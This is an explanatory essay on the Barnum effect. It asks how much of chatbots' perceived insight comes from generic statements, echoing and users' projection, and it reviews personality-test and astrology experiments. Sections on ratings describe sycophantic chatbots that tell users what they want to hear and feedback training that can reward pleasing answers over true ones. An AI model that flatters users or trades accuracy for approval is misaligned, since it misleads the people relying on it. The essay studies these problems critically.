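# How much of a chatbot's perceived insight comes from users reading themselves into generic text

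## Why a reader's sense of being understood is weak evidence of understanding

The Barnum effect, or Forer effect, is the tendency to rate a description as an accurate account of oneself when it is true of most people. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, usually by giving students the results of a sham personality test, and it helps explain why horoscopes and palm readings satisfy customers. It may also partly explain why people who take a personal trouble to a chatbot often say the reply showed real insight into them. Part of that impression could come from the users themselves, who connect the text to their own lives.

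Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is unhappy at work. She has spent four years in the accounts office of a small firm, her manager has just presented her report as his own, and she has dreaded Mondays since her colleague Priya left in March. The invented reply below has a label after each sentence. A *generic* sentence would suit most people who raise the same topic. An *echo* is specific to her only because it repeats what she said. An *inference* is specific to her and goes beyond what she said, so it can be right or wrong.

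> You are more worn down than you let people see. (*generic*) Part of you wants to leave, and part of you is afraid of making the wrong decision. (*generic*) You have given that office four years, and now your manager has presented your report as his own. (*echo*) But I don't think the report is the main trouble. (*inference*) I think Priya was the one person there whose opinion of your work mattered to you, and with her gone you can't see who you are doing it well for. (*inference*) You have more ability than this job is using. (*generic*)

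She might well give this reply six out of seven for understanding. Yet half of its sentences could be sent unchanged to a nurse or a warehouse manager who hates the job, and one repeats her own message. Only the two sentences about what really troubles her could be wrong about her. They are wrong if Priya was just pleasant company at lunch, and only the woman herself can know that. A single score for the whole reply doesn't show which sentences led her to give it.

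This section is about a chatbot's perceived insight into the user, not its ability to solve problems. If a chatbot finds a mistake in a user's quarterly accounts, a colleague can check it, and the mistake is there regardless of how the user feels about the chatbot's tone. Generic advice can also be good. Advice to line up another job before resigning is sensible because it suits nearly everyone. The problem arises when a user takes her feeling of being understood as evidence that the chatbot grasped something particular about her.

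### The terms and their origins

A Barnum statement sounds specific to one person but is true, or easily read as true, of most people. Dickson and Kelly's (1985) review of the early experiments, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, repeats a list of the usual types. Some statements are vague. Some are double-headed, meaning they cover both possibilities, like a remark that you are cheerful but get depressed at times. Others describe what is typical of the reader's group, as when students are told that studying is not always easy, and others flatter the reader. The invented reply has a double-headed statement in its second sentence and a flattering one at the end.

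The base rate of a statement is the share of people in a given group for whom it is true. "Part of you wants to leave" is true of some employees and of a much larger share of those who write to a chatbot about being miserable at work, so a writer can guess a good deal from the topic alone. Paul Meehl named the Barnum effect in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), adopting a colleague's joke about personality descriptions in the manner of the showman P. T. Barnum. Meehl was criticizing clinicians' reports, and he remarked that it is not very illuminating to write of a known psychiatric patient that he has some trouble relating emotionally to others.

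Personal validation means testing a description, or the method behind it, by asking the person described whether it is right. The term comes from Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), which describes giving a whole class the same personality sketch. Forer objected that most people will confirm a statement that applies to most people, so their confirmation is useless as a test. Subjective validation, a term David Marks and Richard Kammann introduced in their 1980 book *The Psychology of the Psychic*, means judging a statement correct because one can find personal meaning in it. Marks (2024), in *Subjective validation*, gives "personal validation" as another name for the same thing, but the terms are worth distinguishing because personal validation is a procedure that a researcher or company can choose to use or avoid, while subjective validation happens in the reader's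 mind and is one reason the procedure fails.

### Four sources of a high rating

The woman's six out of seven could come from generalities that are true of her, her own reading of vague wording, repetition of what she had written, or correct inferences about her.

People don't have to be gullible to accept generalities that are true of them. Dickson and Kelly object to the common assumption in the literature that people who accept Barnum statements lack insight into themselves. Many of the statements do fit, and the reader has nothing to compare them with. In Forer's class, 38 of 39 students accepted that they had a tendency to be critical of themselves, and probably nearly all of them were right. A chatbot's writing style may likewise seem personal to each user even when it hardly varies between them. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, chat transcripts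 and interviews from 24 people who regularly use chatbots for emotional support. It describes the chatbots' language as homogeneous in its personalised, positive and persuasive style, and suggests that this style promotes some of the things that build trust.

Readers supply their own meaning where the wording leaves room for it. Ray Hyman's *Cold Reading* (1977) explains how fortune-tellers persuade strangers that they know all about them, and its most important instruction is to recruit the client's help. The fortune-teller warns that language is imperfect and asks the client to restate each remark in terms of their own life. The client searches memory for a match, and later remembers it as something the fortune-teller said. Robert Todd Carroll's entry on *subjective validation* in The Skeptic's Dictionary describes a séance in which a medium offers the message "I do not walk alone" and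 the client takes it to come from a dead relative who used a wheelchair. The woman with the bad job may do the same when she reads that she is more worn down than she lets people see. She may think of the evening she cried in the car park, and a month later tell a friend that the chatbot somehow knew about it.

Fortune-tellers also impress clients by repeating what the clients have told them. Hyman writes that once clients relax, many simply describe their situation, and the fortune-teller waits a while and repeats it back, to their amazement. This should work less well for a chatbot, because users can scroll up and see that the details came from their own messages. Users do seem to give chatbots little credit for plain repetition. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people attributed understanding to chatbots that went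 beyond repeating their words. But they also credited chatbots that remembered relevant details, which is still repetition, only after a longer delay. A chatbot may need some judgement to choose which detail matters, but it needs none to store it.

Correct inference is the only one of the four that amounts to insight, because the reader learns something about the particular client rather than clients in general. Even cold readers sometimes achieve it. Hyman retells a story about a woman who came to a character reader in the 1930s wearing expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader correctly inferred that her husband had recently died, that she now had little money and stood all day at a job, and that she had come to ask whether it would be proper to remarry so soon.

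To a user, though, an inference and a generality can feel alike. The interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* also valued chatbots that recognised feelings they had not put into words. Sometimes the chatbot will have inferred the feeling. But most people whose manager takes credit for their work are hurt as well as angry, so a reply that mentions hurt when the user mentioned only anger will probably be right, even without any insight into that user. Meehl pointed out that when a report is full of assertions that the base rates make nearly certain, readers may accept a bolder, possibly false claim without much scrutiny. If the two sentences about Priya are wrong, a reader may still accept them because the sentences around them are accurate.

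### Accuracy is not discrimination

In this section, a statement counts as accurate if the people it describes accept it, and as discriminating if they accept it more often than other people do.

Suppose 95% of people accept a statement about themselves, and 95% would also accept it if the author had written it for someone else. A reader's acceptance is then equally likely whether or not the author knew anything about that reader, so it is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the author wrote the statement for this reader by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Here that ratio is 95/95, or 1, so the odds stay the same, even after ten more statements of this kind.

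Suppose another statement is accepted by 80% of its targets but only 10% of other people. The ratio is 8, so if the odds that a reader is a target start out even, acceptance raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. This statement is less accurate than the previous one but much better evidence. Ranking the two by acceptance alone would put the one that provides no evidence first.

Even after a reader says yes to the 80/10 statement, the odds that its author knew the reader can be less than even. If only one statement in ten comes from an author who knew the reader, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and a yes raises them to 8 to 9, slightly less than even. Meehl worked through the same arithmetic for clinical tests. If a test detects 80% of brain-damaged patients and has a 15% false positive rate, most of its positive results will be wrong on a ward where one patient in ten has brain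 damage.

Researchers sometimes prompt a language model to answer survey questions as a particular person would, which makes it that person's "digital twin". In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given rich personal data reached an accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only the person's demographics reached 0.746, twins given no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. So about nine-tenths of the improvement over random answering required no information about the individual. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real differences among people averaged only about 0.20. Someone who saw only the 0.748 could easily conclude that the model understood each person well.

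In a test of the medium Allison Dubois, a widow in England scored Dubois's reading as 73% accurate, which the experimenter, Gary Schwartz, called extraordinarily high. Carroll points out that Schwartz does not mention sending the same reading to other widows. Without their scores for comparison, we can't tell whether 73% is high.

Readers find it hard to judge whether a description would fit other people equally well. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum recalls in Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect* that whenever he ran the classroom demonstration, some student would object that the high rating was right because everyone had received "MY description". The rest of the class would laugh because they all felt the same way.

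People can distinguish between how accurate a description is and how specific it is to them. Dickson and Kelly report a 1984 study by Harris and Greene that asked about the two separately. Subjects rated generic "Barnum" feedback as more accurate than feedback from a genuine personality test, but less individual. Other studies, which asked less directly, found that people rated a stock sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suspect that people draw the distinction only when a researcher asks them to. Asking users "did it understand you?" does not prompt them to draw it.

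### Ratings and votes as personal validation

Much of the evidence that assistants understand their users comes from the users themselves, who click a thumbs-up, fill in a seven-point scale or pick the better of two replies. When the reply is about the user, each of these is what Forer called personal validation, in which people judge for themselves whether a description fits them. Picking between two replies doesn't solve this, because it only shows which one a single user prefers. Testing whether a reply is specific to its user requires comparing how well the same reply fits at least two people.

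Users may feel understood because a chatbot agrees with them, and agreeing requires no knowledge of them beyond the opinion they have just expressed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants could choose between a sycophantic chatbot (one that tells users what they would like to hear), a neutral one and one that challenged them, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to report that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to report that it gave the most objective advice.

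Some evaluations reward replies that make users feel understood. Under the rubric in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), a judge comparing two replies favours the one that makes the user feel "understood" and looks for replies that avoid stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel". Checking for stock phrases is a sensible way to catch lazy writing, but it will not catch a well-written Barnum statement such as "You are more worn down than you let people see", which contains none.

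Hyman describes a feedback loop that arises when satisfaction is the only test. Pleased clients convince the reader that the method works, and the reader's growing confidence convinces more clients. Hyman himself came to believe in palmistry this way while reading palms for money as a teenager. When he followed a professional mentalist's suggestion to tell clients the opposite of what the lines indicated, they were just as pleased. Dickson and Kelly raise the same worry about clinicians, whose clients may praise vague interpretations more than accurate, specific ones. With chatbots, the same loop can occur in training, because developers use people's ratings to adjust their models. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), an MIT thesis, links personal validation to sycophancy because training on human feedback can favour answers that match users' preferences over answers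 that are true.

A recent field study, *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to compare how well users felt understood with how accurately an agent read their emotions. In the study, 19 people used an emotional-support agent for two weeks, over 1,093 recorded sessions. In each session, the agent estimated from the user's account of an event how pleasant, how aroused and how much in control the user felt. Users rated the same three things themselves and never saw the agent's estimates. They scored the agent's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average. If that score depended on the agent's accuracy, larger errors should have gone with lower scores. The correlations between error and score were close to zero, with intervals of −0.17 to 0.15 for pleasantness, −0.08 to 0.13 for arousal and −0.05 to 0.26 for control.

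On the one kind of accuracy that Quan and colleagues could measure, users' sense of being understood did not indicate whether the agent was right. The agent may still have understood something. Its estimates of pleasantness followed the users' own ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.68), and three numbers capture only a small part of what people mean by understanding. An agent can misjudge how upset someone is and still be right about why. The users also had criticisms, and 14 of the 19 said they had met generic responses.

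Ratings still have some value, and for some purposes nothing can replace them, since only the woman in the accounts office knows what Priya meant to her. Forer thought an overall verdict was more misleading than separate judgements of each statement, and a user's rejection of a specific claim is more informative than general approval. But his main condition for trusting a client's confirmation was that the predictions should differ from one client to the next and prove right for each. For a chatbot, that means finding out how users rate replies meant for someone else.

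## Experiments in which everyone gets the same description

To make sure a description contains no knowledge of its reader, researchers can write it in advance and give everyone the same text. If people still call it accurate, the writer's insight into them can't be the reason. Psychologists ran many experiments like this between the 1940s and the 1980s, and most followed the design of Forer's experiment on his own students.

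### Forer's class

Forer told his introductory psychology class about a test he had devised, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which covers things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes. The students asked to take it, and 39 did. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most from an astrology book sold at newsstands. The students wanted to keep the contents private, which helped Forer hide this, and a quiz that day gave him an excuse to seat them two seats apart.

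The students then scored the test and the sketch from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave the sketch a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of 4.26. The test had a mean of 4.31, with only one score below 4. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

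The students had also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and here they were more selective, accepting an average of 10.2 of the 13. All but one agreed that they sometimes had serious doubts about whether they had made the right decision. But only 18 accepted that their sexual adjustment had presented problems, and only 12 that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Twenty-three accepted that they had a great deal of unused capacity, one rejected it, and 15 were uncertain.

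Students who accepted more statements tended to give the sketch a higher score, but not the test. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that students approved of the test once the sketch met their own minimum standard, and that further hits or misses made no difference. If chatbot users judge the same way, someone who notices several wrong guesses in a reply may still believe the chatbot is good at understanding people.

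Three weeks later Forer told the class that he had erased the names from their rating sheets, and asked them to write down their scores from memory. Of the 32 students present, eight remembered giving the sketch a lower score than they had, and none remembered a higher one. The mean remembered score was 4.06, compared with 4.34 originally. Forer thought the students were protecting their self-esteem, since by then they knew about the trick. But they had been just as wrong about the test itself, and his explanation doesn't account for why they remembered their ratings of it with little overall change (three remembered a lower score and two a higher one). People's later reports of how impressed they were can therefore differ from what they said at the time.

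### What raises and lowers acceptance

Snyder and Larson (1972) were the first to test whether people rate a sketch as more accurate when they think it is about them. They told one group of students that the text was written specifically for them and another that it was generally true of people. According to Dickson and Kelly, the "for you" group rated it as more accurate, and six later publications reported the same result. Two other teams found no significant difference, though their averages mostly differed in the same direction. Danis's Quebec master's thesis, *L'effet Barnum* (1980), describes how Snyder refined the test in 1974 with a stock horoscope. One group was told that it was true of people in general, another that Snyder had based it on their year and month of birth, and a third that he had also used the exact day. Acceptance was higher in the second group than in the first,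 and highest in the third.

The wording was the same for everyone, so the extra acceptance must have come from the belief that the statements were personal, not from the statements being truer. A chatbot's reply encourages that belief without any deception, because it answers the user's own message.

In most experiments that have compared favourable and unfavourable sketches, people accepted the favourable ones more readily. The main exception is a 1973 study by Dmitruk and colleagues, who had judges score the subjects' comments instead of asking the subjects for ratings. When other researchers asked for ratings directly, they found the usual difference.

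In Danis's experiment, 44 psychology students took a bogus personality test and received either a favourable or an unfavourable sketch on the same 11 themes. Students rated how well the sketch described them on a nine-point scale. The favourable sketch averaged 7.29 and the unfavourable one 4.93. They also rated how well the statements described most people. In the average of the two ratings, favourability accounted for about 45% of the variation between students, a very large effect.

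People may accept the favourable statements because they are flattering, but these statements may also be more often true. Snyder and Shenkel (1976) asked a separate group of students how well each statement described people in general, and the favourable statements scored higher. Once they adjusted for this, favourability no longer had a significant effect on acceptance. Danis doubted that the adjustment was fair, because "people in general" is so vague that students may simply think of themselves. Still, a statement doesn't have to be flattering to be accepted. The two statements that Forer's students accepted most often were that they were critical of themselves and that they doubted their decisions.

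The kind of test matters much less. In a 1974 experiment by Snyder, students rated the sketch 4.54 when it supposedly came from a projective test, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. They rated it 4.36 when it supposedly came from an interview and 4.22 for an objective test, in which people answer fixed questions. These differences were statistically significant, but other teams found only weak trends in the same direction. In a study by Collins and colleagues (1977), the sketch got 3.84 with a satirical personality test and 4.06 with a valid one. *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* (Snyder, Larsen and Bloom, 1976) found no difference between sketches supposedly based on psychological testing, handwriting and astrology.

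An impressive tester does not raise acceptance much either. Ulrich and colleagues (1963) had students give personality tests to their friends and then hand them a stock sketch. The friends rated it at 4.05, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment with a professional psychologist, and Dickson and Kelly count the two as equally accepted. Status does seem to matter when the sketch is unfavourable. Halperin and colleagues (1976) presented sketches as the work of an undergraduate, a graduate student or a clinical psychologist who directed a mental health centre. People accepted the favourable sketch equally from all three, but were less willing to accept the unfavourable one from the undergraduate.

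For chatbots, the most relevant comparison is between a computer and a person. Snyder and Larson found no significant difference between computer printouts and handwritten sketches. Danis tried to make the computer more conspicuous by having half the students take the test at a terminal. These students rated their printed sketches 5.69 on average, and the other half rated their handwritten ones 5.63. With 22 students in each group, the experiment can't rule out a true difference of about half a point, but there was no sign of one, even for the unfavourable sketches.

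Orpen and Jamotte (1975) also compared a computer, a psychologist and a fellow student, with 29 subjects for each. Dickson and Kelly give the means as 3.48, 3.48 and 2.37, and say the differences were not significant. A gap of more than a point would normally be significant with groups of that size, so the 2.37 is probably a misprint.

In *Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures* (1995), Rutledge first asked 35 students to rate their trust in three kinds of tester on a ten-point scale. They gave clinical psychologists 7.2, clinicians with a master's degree 5.5 and computers 4.9. The students then rated the accuracy of a sketch supposedly written by one of the three. The supposed author had no detectable effect on these ratings, but students whose average trust in the three was above the median rated the sketch 86% accurate, while the rest rated it 72%.

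### Is it rational to accept the sketch?

Forer thought his students accepted the description because its statements were true of most people. Others, including Hyman, Marks and Kammann, thought that readers also project their own meaning onto vague wording.

Christopher Layne made the strongest case for the simpler view in 1979. As Danis summarises it, if gullibility caused the Barnum effect, gullible people should accept stock sketches more readily than others, and the evidence did not show this. One study cited in Danis's thesis found that very trusting and very distrustful people accepted the sketches equally. Layne concluded that accepting them is rational and that the effect is just people "rating accurate descriptions of themselves as accurate descriptions of themselves". An experiment by Greene, Baucom and Macon (1980) fits this view. Twenty students got a sketch made of statements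 that apply to most people, and they rated it as more accurate than another 20 students rated a sketch made of less widely applicable statements.

But even if Forer's students were right to accept the statements, they were wrong to take them as evidence for the test. The effect of the "for you" label is also hard to explain on Layne's account, which implies that the same words should be equally acceptable under either label. For this reason, Layne himself reported with Michels in 1979 that high base rates were not enough to explain acceptance.

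Suggestion may explain part of the remainder. Delaney and Woodyard (1974) gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change, then had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Those described as high rated themselves higher on these traits. If reading a description changes how people see themselves, they may come to agree with it even if it was wrong when they first read it.

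The disagreement over base rates and projection is hard to settle because researchers usually measure the base rate of a statement by asking people whether it is true of them. Take Forer's last statement, that security is one of your major goals in life. One student might think of a steady salary and another of a happy marriage. Both would mark the statement as true and count towards its base rate, although they had agreed to different things. A high base rate therefore doesn't show that readers added nothing. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them what they took the statement to mean, and preferably check their answers with someone who knows them.

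The distinction hardly matters for some statements. Another of the 13, roughly that "at times you are extroverted" and at other times introverted, is true of most people however they read it. Readers can project more into a statement like "you have a great deal of unused capacity", because they have to decide what the capacity is and how much is a great deal. The same is true of the chatbot's remark to the woman in the accounts office that she has more ability than her job is using.

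### Accurate but not unique

Roger Greene (1977) thought readers realised that the sketch would also fit other people, provided they were asked properly. He asked students both how accurate the sketch was and how well it described them as unique individuals. They said it was accurate but could apply just as well to their classmates.

If Greene's students could see that the text was generic, this seems to conflict with the studies in which people judged a stock sketch truer of themselves than of people in general. Danis's students also did so, with average ratings of 6.11 for themselves and 5.22 for others.

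Snyder and two colleagues replied in 1978 that Greene's study had conceptual, methodological and statistical flaws, such as not varying the order of the questions. Greene conceded that the method could be improved but stood by the conclusion, and in 1980 reported two further experiments with 58 students. These did not persuade Danis either, who argued from comparisons of group averages that 49 of the 58 had failed to notice that the sketch was not unique to them.

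Dickson and Kelly offer several ways to reconcile the results. Besides suggesting that people notice the difference only when asked about it directly, they point out that the two methods may not measure the same thing. A description can be truer of me than of the average person without being unique to me. They also cite evidence from Baucom and Greene (1979) that readers don't regard many of the usual statements as universal. Someone who accepts such a statement may reasonably think it says something distinctive.

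The point about different measures seems to resolve most of the conflict. In Danis's experiment, the gap between self and others came almost entirely from the favourable sketch, which scored 7.29 for oneself and 5.70 for others. The unfavourable one scored 4.93 and 4.73. So the students were willing to believe that a criticism applied to everyone, but thought that they deserved the compliments more than other people did. Even then, they put the compliments above the midpoint of the scale for others. People like these could easily tell Greene that the sketch was not unique to them. (Danis always asked about the self first, so the order of the questions may also have contributed.)

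Two later studies are less favourable to Greene. Rutledge found a correlation of 0.76 between ratings of accuracy and uniqueness, and took this as evidence against the claim that students can tell the two apart. But the correlation shows only that students who rated the sketch as more accurate also tended to rate it as more unique. They could all still have considered it less unique than accurate. Rutledge also asked a leading question, which included the statement that "an effort was made" to create a profile that fitted students as unique individuals.

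In *Belief in Astrology* (1991), French, Fowler and colleagues set out to answer the objection that people are being rational. They gave 52 people, mostly sixth-form students, three computer-printed horoscopes: one based on the reader's date of birth, one cast for somebody else, and Forer's sketch without the statement about sex. Participants rated Forer's sketch the most accurate, at 3.69 out of 5, against 3.08 and 3.06 for the other two. Twenty people thought Forer's sketch was evidence for astrology, while 12 thought so of the other person's horoscope and 11 of their own.

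The participants also rated each text on a four-point scale from "very general" to "very applicable to you personally". Forer's sketch averaged 2.96, close to "quite applicable", and the two horoscopes averaged 2.33 and 2.42. (The published table lists these figures in the row for strong believers, but they are consistent with the subgroup averages only if they describe the whole sample.) French and colleagues took this to show that people don't realise how widely the sketch applies. However, their scale put "general" and "applicable to you" at opposite ends, so participants who thought the sketch applied both to them and to everyone else couldn't say so. Greene's separate questions handled this better.

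### Replications since 2000

Researchers have paid less attention to the Barnum effect since the 1980s, but some have re-examined the statements. For *A new look at an old phenomenon* (2005), Davis had 386 people rate how well 441 statements from astrology books described them. She counted a statement as a Barnum statement if more than 72.5% of both men and women endorsed it. 150 statements qualified, but most of Forer's original 13 did not.

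In Forer's own class, eight of the 13 would have passed the same cut-off, ignoring the split by sex. The difference may be due to the half-century between the studies or to the kind of people who took part. Forer's students may also have accepted more statements because they thought the statements were test results about them, which would count against the view that his sketch succeeded simply by being true of everyone. Davis also found that people endorsed Barnum statements more when the statements were socially desirable and when others saw them as true of people in general.

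Flattering statements also tend to be true of many people, so it is hard to tell which property makes people accept them. Roberta Farley-Icard's thesis *Factors that influence the Barnum Effect* adds "rare virtues" and "common faults" to separate the two properties. People should accept the rare virtues if flattery is what matters, and the common faults if truth is.

Other researchers have used the effect to make people trust a fictitious algorithm. In the four experiments of *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, a computer program asked participants dummy personality questions and gave all of them the same vague report before recommending politicians or dating partners. Participants rated its accuracy at an average of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.65. This is about one standard deviation above the midpoint, so the effect still occurs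 when the supposed expert is an algorithm.

The table puts the main ratings on a common scale, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 100 the highest.

| Experiment | Supposed source of the text | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forer | Personality test | 85 |
| Danis, favourable sketch | Personality test | 79 |
| Danis, unfavourable sketch | Personality test | 49 |
| French and colleagues | Horoscope | 67 |
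| Rutledge, less and more trusting students | Personality test | 72 and 86 |
| *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* | Algorithm | 71 |

The scales were worded differently and the readers differed, so small gaps between the scores mean little. Still, apart from the unfavourable sketch, texts written with no knowledge of the reader get between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the maximum score. Forer's 4.3 out of 5 is at the upper end of that range and is not typical.

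### The missing comparison

Forer did not give his students a real description of themselves, so his results don't show whether they would have rated one higher than the astrology-book text, which scored 4.3. If a careful description based on long interviews had scored 4.9, the students would have been able to tell insight from the astrology text, despite rating that text generously. If it had also scored 4.3, there would have been no sign that they could, and if it had scored 3.8, they would have preferred the astrology text.

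This limits what we can learn about chatbots from the experiments. Suppose a company sends the same stock reply to a thousand unhappy employees, and they rate it six out of seven for understanding. That would prove that a reply can get a six without any knowledge of the person, but not that the woman in the accounts office was wrong to give a six to the reply she received, or that she wouldn't have noticed if the two sentences about Priya had been missing.

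The difference between readers' ratings of a real reply and a stock one may not measure the real reply's insight. A correct, specific remark might replace a flattering generality and please readers less, so a very insightful reply could be rated no higher than the stock one. To test whether readers can recognise a description of themselves, an experimenter has to offer them a genuine one alongside the fake, as Norman Sundberg did in 1955.

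## Experiments in which people try to pick out their own description

Sundberg's students filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that psychologists use in clinics. They then compared a genuine interpretation of their own answers with a fake one. If they had guessed, about half would have picked the genuine one. Later accounts usually say that 59% chose the fake, though Dickson and Kelly discuss the experiment without giving that figure. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't show that people prefer fakes, because 59% is clearly different from 50% only in a sample of about 120 or more. Women tended to prefer the fake, but men did not. The safest reading is that the students couldn't tell which interpretation was theirs.

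A genuine interpretation is at a disadvantage in this kind of test because some of its specific claims will be wrong. A student who simply counts accurate statements may choose the fake, even if the genuine one contains much more information specific to her.

Tone and length can matter as well. Two judges who later reviewed Sundberg's texts counted five favourable statements for every unfavourable one in the interpretations students accepted most, but only two in those they accepted least. Sundberg also noticed that students accepted shorter texts more readily. An experimenter testing whether people recognise themselves therefore has to make the two texts about equally flattering and equally long, and they should look alike too. In a 1972 experiment, O'Dell gave all the subjects computer printouts, so the format did not reveal whether an interpretation was real or fake.

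In Harris and Greene's 1984 experiment, people rated Barnum feedback as more accurate but less individual than genuine feedback. The experiment also included feedback based on inverted personality test scores, so that someone who scored high for sociability would read that they were unsociable. According to Dickson and Kelly, people rated this feedback as less accurate than the Barnum feedback, but again as more individual. So a description can seem individual just because it is specific, even if it is the opposite of what the person's own answers imply. A chatbot user who says that a reply was "really about me" may also be reacting to how specific it is, so the two sentences about Priya could get that response whether or not they were right.

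Training seems to help people notice the difference between genuine and generic descriptions. Schroeder and Lesyk (1976) asked students to rate how informative and useful a genuine MMPI sketch and a Barnum sketch were. First-year psychology students rated the two about the same, while students of clinical psychology rated the genuine one higher on both.

### Choosing between two specific descriptions

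If the false description is as specific as the true one, neither has the advantage of being vaguer. Greene, Harris and Macon (1979) used equally specific descriptions based on the California Psychological Inventory, which has 480 true-or-false questions and gives scores on 18 scales such as dominance and self-control. Students had to choose between their own profile and its inverse, so the chance rate was 50%. The inverse is about the easiest false description to reject, since it says the opposite of the true profile on everything. Final-year and graduate students could reliably pick their own profile, but second-year students could not.

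There were only 17 second-year students, though, and at least 13 would have had to choose correctly for the result to be statistically significant. If students like them recognised their own profile 70% of the time, a group of 17 would reach 13 only about four times in ten. In a second experiment, second-year students did pick their own profile more often than chance. They were even better at recognising their scores on an aptitude test, which measures things like verbal reasoning. Greene and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found no self-recognition in inexperienced students because the effect was small and easy to miss.

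In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) used a harder decoy, a false option that the person has to reject. They asked 52 college students to complete the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a questionnaire about five broad personality traits, and to give the date, time and place of their birth. Three weeks later, each student received a summary of their own personality scores and one of their natal chart, which shows the positions of the planets at birth. They also received both types of summary for another student, picked at random. For each type, they had to choose which summary was their own, so the chance rate was again 50%.

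In *Psychology vs Astrology*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2012) reports that 80% of students identified their own personality summary, but that students did no better than guessing with the astrological ones. If every student either recognised their personality summary or guessed, about 60% recognised it and half of the rest guessed right. When asked which of the four summaries fitted them best, 55% chose their own personality summary, 10% the other student's, and 35% one of the two astrological ones. If they had all guessed, about 25% would have chosen each summary.

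Yet the students' accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of summary. People can thus overrate the accuracy of a description that isn't theirs and still prefer their own when they see both. Forer's students couldn't have shown this because they had only one text to judge.

The 80% is weaker evidence that people recognise insight, because the summaries came from the students' own answers. A student who had agreed that she worried a lot might read that she was anxious, which is close to repeating her answer. Neuroskeptic was struck that a fifth of the students still failed, and saw this as a sign of the limits of self-report. In a comment on the post, Sanjay Srivastava replied that the questionnaire combines answers in ways that are not obvious to the person who gave them, so we should expect recognition to be better than chance but imperfect. If that is right, the summaries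 told students something they hadn't said directly, although they had supplied all the information.

### When strangers choose the same description

*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) describes an experiment that *Nature* published in 1985. Astrologers used volunteers' natal charts to write descriptions of them, and each volunteer tried to pick out their own from three. Guessing would be right one time in three, and the astrologers who advised Carlson predicted that at least half of the volunteers would choose correctly. Of the 83 volunteers, 28 (34%) did.

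Carlson tried to keep clues out of the texts. The astrologers followed a fixed format with a length limit and could not mention the volunteer's age or the chart itself. Otherwise, a volunteer who knew she had "Aries ascending" could have found her description from those two words. Carlson also banned advice, since a volunteer might reject an accurate description because she disagreed with its advice.

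Volunteers could still have chosen a description because it matched what they knew about their star sign, or because it was more attractive than the others. Carlson therefore also gave each volunteer's three descriptions to a second person, who had the same star sign but was born at least three years earlier or later. None of the three was about this person. If the comparison group chose the volunteers' own descriptions as often as the volunteers did, the volunteers' choices were no evidence that the descriptions fitted them.

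Some of the volunteers also tried to pick their own CPI profile out of three, and Carlson again used a comparison group. The table gives the share of each group that chose the volunteer's description.

| Type of description | Chance | Volunteers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrologer's description | 33% | 34% (28 of 83) | 45% (42 of 94) |
| CPI profile | 33% | 45% (25 of 56) | 42% (21 of 50) |

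Volunteers picked their own CPI profile 45% of the time, against a chance rate of 33%. This is weak evidence that they recognized themselves, because a comparison group, to whom none of the profiles belonged, chose the same ones nearly as often. The volunteers' lead was less than three percentage points, and with groups this small the true difference could be anywhere from about −16 to 22 points. For the astrologers' descriptions, the comparison group did better than the volunteers, which Carlson attributed to chance.

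A text's appeal can strongly affect how often people choose it. In *Assessing the Content of Advice from Practitioners Claiming Paranormal Ability*, O'Keeffe (2004) asked 139 people to read all 12 horoscopes from a newspaper and choose the one that fitted them best. Sixteen chose the horoscope for their own sign, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. On the second of the study's two days, 27 of 93 people chose Pisces, which told readers not to worry and to believe in themselves, and nobody chose Leo. When choices are this uneven, people born under Pisces will often pick their own sign's horoscope and people born under Leo hardly ever will, even if astrology is worthless.

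Comparison also seems to make readers more critical. O'Keeffe gave another 27 people a horoscope page for a couple of minutes and asked how accurate the astrologer was. People who read more horoscopes tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.58). Some who read more than one complained that the horoscopes repeated each other or would fit anyone. O'Keeffe points out that believers may have read only their own sign while sceptics read around, so comparison may not have lowered the ratings. It is still a plausible cause, and chatbot users are like people who read only their own sign, because they rarely see what the chatbot tells others.

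### Poor descriptions and poor self-knowledge

Carlson did not count the volunteers' failure against astrology, because they had also failed to recognise their CPI profiles. If people can't pick out a sound description of themselves, their failure to pick out an astrologer's isn't evidence against the astrologer. Including a description of known quality helps show whether they can. In Wyman and Vyse's experiment, the students' success with the personality summaries makes their failure with the astrological ones more informative.

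Carlson lists several possible reasons for the failure with the CPI. Volunteers had to use a written guide to interpret the profiles, which were graphs of 18 scores, and some may have found this difficult. Some may have avoided a profile that showed traits they didn't want to admit to. The test may measure qualities by which people don't easily recognise themselves, or people may be bad at recognising accurate descriptions in general. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

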